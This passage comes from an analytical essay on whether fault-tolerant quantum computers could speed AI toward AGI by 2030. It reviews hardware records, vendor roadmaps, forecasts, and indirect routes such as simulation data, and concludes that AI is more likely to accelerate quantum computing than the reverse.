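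The weights do take up a lot of memory. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that language models grew 410-fold every two years while memory capacity only doubled. A quantum method that could shrink a language model as much as the film classifier was shrunk would be very valuable, but nobody has shown that one exists.

### Markidis's test on DNA sequences

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examined what running the method would require. The quantum state has to stay intact while samples keep arriving, and each sample has to control a calculation already in progress. Today's quantum computers mostly accept complete jobs in batches, so Markidis tried an offline version, in which an ordinary computer first collects the samples and turns them into a finished circuit. This version loses the proven memory advantage because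 the ordinary computer has to store the circuit's description.

The test used 32 artificial DNA sequences in four families, and the task was to match each sequence with another from its family. The method compared how often each four-letter string appeared. The sequences contained 16,288 such strings, counting repeats and overlaps. A simulation with 8,192 random samples found the right family 99% of the time. The estimated similarities between sequences still contained errors with that many samples, so getting a useful answer can take fewer samples than copying the data accurately.

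The circuits were a much bigger problem. For a smaller set of eight sequences, Markidis compiled 1,024 samples into a nine-qubit circuit with about 1.1 million layers of operations, which have to run one after another. Combining repeated updates to the same item reduced this to about 418,000 layers when the algorithm queried the data once, but only to 962,000 when it did so eight times. Markidis concludes that circuits with this many layers are impractical on current devices.

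Each sample took about 1,000 layers before any combining. At 20,000 layers a second, a fault-tolerant computer would read in about 20 samples a second, and a single pass through 10¹³ tokens would take about 16,000 years. Better circuits could reduce this considerably, since Markidis used only light optimisation and assumed each qubit could interact only with its neighbours in a line. Zhao and colleagues also note that the order of most updates doesn't matter, so a larger machine might be able to run many of them in parallel.

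## When useful quantum computers are due and how they could help AI indirectly

Markidis's small DNA test needed circuits with up to about a million layers of operations. IBM (2026) reports that its current Nighthawk processor can accurately run just over 7,500 operations in total on 120 qubits. IBM and Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers from charged atoms, both expect to have a fault-tolerant machine by 2029.

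### Logical qubits in late 2026

Quantinuum has the lowest error rate so far. In October, it announced that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios computer had about five errors per million rounds of error checking (Quantinuum, 2026). Google's Willow chip had 772 per million in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

The team used a colour code, which spreads one logical qubit over 7, 19 or 37 physical ones. Each increase in size cut errors about twelvefold. The team also had to deal with leakage, in which an ion slips into a state that is neither 0 nor 1 and that the code can't repair. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) describes laser pulses that push such ions back, leaving an ordinary error that the code can fix.

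The record is for storing information, which is easier than calculating with it. The error rate for a simple operation between two logical qubits was about seven per 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether errors stay this rare in more complex operations.

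Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion. The arithmetic is easy to check. A colour code of distance d, where a larger distance means it can survive more errors at once, uses this many physical qubits:

(3d² + 1) / 4

The team tested distances 3, 5 and 7, which use 7, 19 and 37 qubits. Reducing errors from five per million to one in a trillion takes a little over six more twelvefold cuts. Each step adds two to the distance, so six steps lead from distance 7 to distance 19. That distance needs 271 qubits per logical qubit, or about 27,000 for 100 logical qubits, plus helper qubits for the error checks. The projection assumes that errors keep falling twelvefold per step on a machine 300 times larger than Helios.

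IBM has used more logical qubits, but with much weaker protection against errors. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment, in which a quantum computer runs a complicated circuit many times and returns a random string of bits each time. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that the experiment used 70 encoded qubits and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. The T gates matter because an ordinary computer can easily simulate circuits of this kind that lack them.

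The code in this experiment detected errors but didn't correct them, and the researchers discarded the runs in which it found any. Even with those runs removed, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) could guarantee a fidelity of only 0.349, where 1 means that the machine prepared exactly the intended state. Discarding runs also works only for short calculations. If every step had a 1% chance of an error, only about one run in 23,000 would complete 1,000 steps without one. Ordinary computers soon calculated the exact probabilities for a first 70-qubit version of the experiment, whose qubits were arranged in a line.

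Google has worked on improving T gates. Most error-correcting codes can't perform them directly, so each one uses up a specially prepared "magic state". In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) grew these states from smaller ones and discarded those that failed a check. This reduced the error fortyfold, to about one in 10,000, and kept 8% of attempts. The result appeared in *Science* in October 2026 (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026, *Bringing the magic*). Losing 92% of attempts is tolerable because the computer can prepare the states separately from the main calculation. But a calculation with a million T gates of this quality would suffer about 100 errors, so long calculations will need T gates with fewer errors.

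Neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in place with light, are easier to scale up. Infleqtion, which builds them, ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that its code also only detects errors.

| Developer | Shown by late 2026 | Time per cycle | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (superconducting) | Logical memory with 772 errors per million rounds | About a microsecond | "Commercially relevant" machines by the end of the decade |
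| IBM (superconducting) | 70 logical qubits, with faulty runs discarded | About a microsecond | About 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029 |
| Quantinuum (trapped ions) | Logical memory with five errors per million rounds | Roughly a thousand times longer | A fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, by 2029 |
| Infleqtion (neutral atoms) | 30 logical qubits, errors detected only | Milliseconds | None included here |

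The most accurate machines are therefore also slow. At 20,000 reliable operations a second, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for superconducting hardware, 100 million operations take 83 minutes. On a machine a thousand times slower, they take 58 days. In *Building superconducting and neutral atom quantum computers*, Neven (2026) gives the same trade-off as the reason Google now works on both superconducting circuits and neutral atoms. Superconducting machines have run millions of cycles but still have to reach tens of thousands of qubits. Neutral-atom arrays already have about ten thousand qubits, but nobody has shown that they can run long circuits.

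### How well developers have kept to their schedules

IBM publishes the most detailed targets and has met several of them. In November 2025 it expected its Nighthawk processor to reach 7,500 gates by the end of 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025). It released that version in September. It has also moved its target for connecting 1,000 or more qubits from 2028 to 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that IBM's decoder, the system that works out which errors have occurred, was fast enough for real-time use a year early.

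IBM's record on the parts needed for fault tolerance is less clear. IBM (2025) promised a processor called Kookaburra for 2026, its first module to combine memory for encoded information with the logic to process it. IBM's November 2026 announcement of new processors doesn't mention Kookaburra. It reports a fidelity of 99.3% for links between chips, against a target of 99.9%, so the links fail about seven times as often as the target allows.

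IBM (2026) nevertheless says that Starling, its first fault-tolerant computer, remains on course for 2029. The target is 100 million operations, about 13,000 times what Nighthawk can do now, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. A US Energy Department competition, with up to $215 million available, has a much lower target for a year earlier. OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* gives it as 100 logical qubits and 100,000 difficult operations by the end of 2028. The two totals may count different operations, but IBM's plan still implies a very large jump in its last year. Meeting targets for noisy chips is decent evidence that IBM can manufacture what it designs, but rather weak evidence that it can make this jump on time.

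Even if Starling arrived on time, it would be far too small to train a language model. Loading 10¹³ training tokens, at one operation each, would take 100,000 times as many operations as IBM expects the machine to complete before an error ruins the result.

### Outside forecasts

The market research firm Gartner predicts that no production AI application will run on quantum hardware at meaningful scale through at least 2028. Its analyst Chirag Dekate expects the same for the rest of the decade. Dekate says no peer-reviewed result has shown a quantum advantage for a production AI workload, and that hardware, error correction, connecting software and algorithms would all have to improve together. Most products sold as "quantum AI" either run on ordinary chips, using methods borrowed from quantum physics, or combine a small quantum circuit with an ordinary system.

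The prediction for 2028 is safe, because the developers themselves don't promise a fault-tolerant machine before 2029. IBM's customers already run machine learning on its current processors. The energy company E.ON reported a fifteenfold speed-up in a power grid project, but this was relative to an older IBM quantum processor, so it is no evidence that an ordinary computer would have been slower.

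The US defence research agency DARPA is testing whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer worth more than it costs. In October it moved IBM to the third stage of the programme, in which independent experts test companies' hardware. Passing the earlier stages shows that DARPA found IBM's plans credible, but it isn't a forecast that they will succeed.

Some of the earliest outside forecasts come from people who study threats to encryption. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) forecast that a successful quantum attack on RSA, a widely used encryption method, will become more likely than not between 2030 and 2032. They all have some connection with a company that sells protection against such attacks. One of the two forces driving their forecast is software progress that depends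 on AGI, so their early dates aren't independent evidence that quantum computers will bring AGI closer.

### The best case for quantum-assisted AI

Spiropulu and Neven's essay makes the broadest case that AI will eventually need quantum computers. Neven leads Google's quantum laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so both would benefit if they were right, but they also know the hardware better than almost anyone who doubts them.

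Spiropulu and Neven argue that neural networks, whose basic design goes back to the 1950s, became powerful mainly because computers did. Ordinary hardware is now running into limits of cost and energy, so they expect the next large gain to come from a different kind of machine. They also argue that the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform, and that quantum mechanics allows more operations than ordinary chips use. They conclude that the most advanced AI should eventually use these additional operations.

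The argument from physics is plausible in the very long run, but it leaves out price. Quantum operations are physically possible today, but Gundlach and colleagues estimated that they cost 10¹³ times too much. The argument also gives no date, though at the end of the essay the two predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it turns 100. That would be 2050 if AI began with Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence, or 2056 if it began with the workshop that gave the field its name. Neven expects commercially relevant quantum computers by 2030, so even he seems to allow two decades or more between useful machines and AI that depends on them.

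The essay's most speculative suggestion is that consciousness may arise from quantum processes. If that were true, an AI on ordinary chips might never have experiences. The forecasts of AGI wouldn't change, because they depend on what a system can do.

Companies train large models across several distant data centres, and the links between them can slow training. Spiropulu and Neven point out that sending superpositions of light instead of ordinary signals could, for some tasks, greatly reduce how much the sites have to exchange. That would require a quantum network between data centres as well as quantum processors in them. Their strongest examples, though, involve using quantum computers to produce scientific data rather than to train language models.

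### From a simulated molecule to a stronger AI model

An exact quantum description of a molecule's electrons grows exponentially with their number. Chemists therefore use approximations on ordinary computers, then train neural networks on the results to predict how other molecules behave. The networks reproduce errors in the data, which are worst when electrons influence one another strongly, as in many catalysts and magnetic materials. A quantum computer could represent the electrons directly and provide more accurate training data.

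Spiropulu and Neven give the example of fusion energy, where engineers need to know how fast particles slow down in extremely hot, dense fuel. Experiments reach these conditions for a few billionths of a second at most, and the two estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. They also describe work by Google and researchers at Berkeley in which the behaviour of atomic nuclei revealed details of the shape of small organic molecules. If scaled up, the method could add to the data on protein structures, which took 50 years to collect and made the protein-folding model AlphaFold possible.

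Quantum computers can already do a little of this. In 2026, IBM and Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated magnetic materials and got results that agreed with neutron experiments. This was a useful test of the machine, but the experimental data already existed. A simulation becomes valuable as training data when neither an experiment nor an ordinary computer can provide the answer.

Quantum computers would produce little data at first. If each calculation used all of Starling's 100 million operations at 20,000 a second, the machine could finish about 6,300 in a year, and a single accurate energy may take many repetitions. A few hundred good examples can still help correct what a chemistry model learned from data that is easier to compute but less accurate, though they would be a negligible addition to the trillions of tokens used to train a general model.

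A better chemistry model is also several steps away from AGI. AGI has to match skilled people, and skilled chemists work without fault-tolerant quantum computers. Better chemistry would bring AGI closer only if it improved something that AI development depends on, most obviously chips or energy.

Suppose a quantum computer starts work at the end of 2029 and finds a better chip material within a year. Laboratory tests might take another year and bringing the material into factories three more, which is optimistic because chipmakers change their processes carefully. Building a data centre would then take two years and training a model up to nine months, so the first model to benefit would appear around autumn 2037. If AI halved the time for every step, that model would appear in late 2033. Fusion power would take longer, because someone would also have to build the reactors.

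Quantum sensors offer another source of data. Normally a sensor records its measurements as ordinary numbers, which destroys most of the information in a quantum state. A quantum computer connected to the sensor could process the state before anyone measures it. Researchers from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere showed in 2022, on a noisy processor, that this can reveal a pattern from exponentially fewer examples. To study nature this way, engineers would have to transfer fragile states from sensors to computers, and the technology for that is still at the research stage. Spiropulu and Neven mainly suggest using the method to search for dark matter and new particles, which has no obvious connection to a general AI model.

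| Route | Steps after a working fault-tolerant computer | Could it affect general AI by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations as training data | Run many accurate calculations, train a chemistry model, use it to improve chips or energy | A better chemistry model perhaps, but hardly a better general one |
| Materials for chips or energy | Find the material, test it, adapt factories, build data centres, train a model | No; 2033 to 2037 on optimistic assumptions |
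| Quantum sensors | Connect sensors to the computer, run experiments, train scientific models | No, and the link to general AI is unclear |

The table assumes that Starling or Apollo arrives on time. Even then, developers would already have committed to the new data centres for models due by the end of 2030, so a discovery made immediately would come too late for that hardware. Other specialists expect slower progress. In August 2025, Acampora and colleagues listed working methods for molecular simulation and new materials as goals for five to ten years ahead, and fully quantum AI models as a goal for more than ten years ahead.

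### What AI already does for quantum computing

AI is already helping quantum computing, most clearly in decoding. Error checks show that something has gone wrong but not exactly what, because different errors can produce the same pattern of warnings. A decoder has to infer the most likely error quickly, before more errors accumulate.

Google's AlphaQubit does this with a transformer. Its developers simulated circuits with known errors and trained the network to link the warnings to those errors. They then refined it on data from a real processor. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate existing decoder, which was too slow for practical use, and 30% fewer than a fast standard one. That first version of AlphaQubit was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

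A 30% reduction is useful because it needs no extra qubits, but it is much smaller than the gain from better hardware and larger codes. On Helios, going up one code size removes about 92% of the errors. Quantinuum lists AI decoders as part of the system behind its October record, but it credits the record to the whole system, including precise hardware and the treatment of leaked ions. Nobody can tell from its announcement how much the AI contributed.

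AI also helps to tune processors, whose many settings affect one another, and to inspect chips for manufacturing faults. Google is training models to predict how a chip's design affects its performance, and eventually aims to automate design. These uses could save engineers a lot of time, though Spiropulu and Neven don't give figures for any of them.

Progress on algorithms has been more surprising. In 2025, Acampora and colleagues named rediscovering known quantum algorithms as a goal for AI over the next three to five years. By November 2026, an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Systems that can prove such results may well find new quantum algorithms too. Spiropulu and Neven suggest looking for them with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs.

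So far, however, AI's most important results in this area have made quantum computers look less necessary. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem narrows the scope for exponential quantum speed-ups, and the new 3-SAT methods run on ordinary computers. An AI that is good at finding algorithms will also look for non-quantum ones, which anyone can run immediately on existing chips.

### Whether the two form a loop

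Spiropulu and Neven expect a virtuous cycle in which AI improves quantum computers and quantum computers improve AI. AI clearly does improve quantum computers, but the cycle would shorten AI timelines only if quantum computers also made a general model noticeably better before 2030, and none of the routes above is fast enough.

Faster quantum development wouldn't change this much. If AI halved the remaining time to Starling, the machine would arrive in mid-2028 instead of at the end of 2029. It would still be limited to about 100 million operations, and developers would still lack an algorithm that trains a useful language model on it. AI could perhaps help design a much larger machine, but people would still have to manufacture, wire and test the chips. Some of the delay is physical. IBM's new cooling modules, for instance, take almost five days to reach 4 kelvin, before the last stage of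 cooling.

An AI that could remove most of these obstacles by 2030 would have to do the work of many skilled physicists and engineers, so it would already be at or close to AGI. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research also suggests that AI companies would benefit from such an AI first, because they can test a new training method in days or weeks on hardware they own. If AGI does arrive by 2030, it is therefore much more likely to speed up quantum computing than to result from it.

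If AGI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, fault-tolerant quantum computers could come first, and there could be ten years or more in which they might improve materials, energy supplies and perhaps some kinds of AI training. A forecast that late should give quantum computing some weight, although how much depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet.
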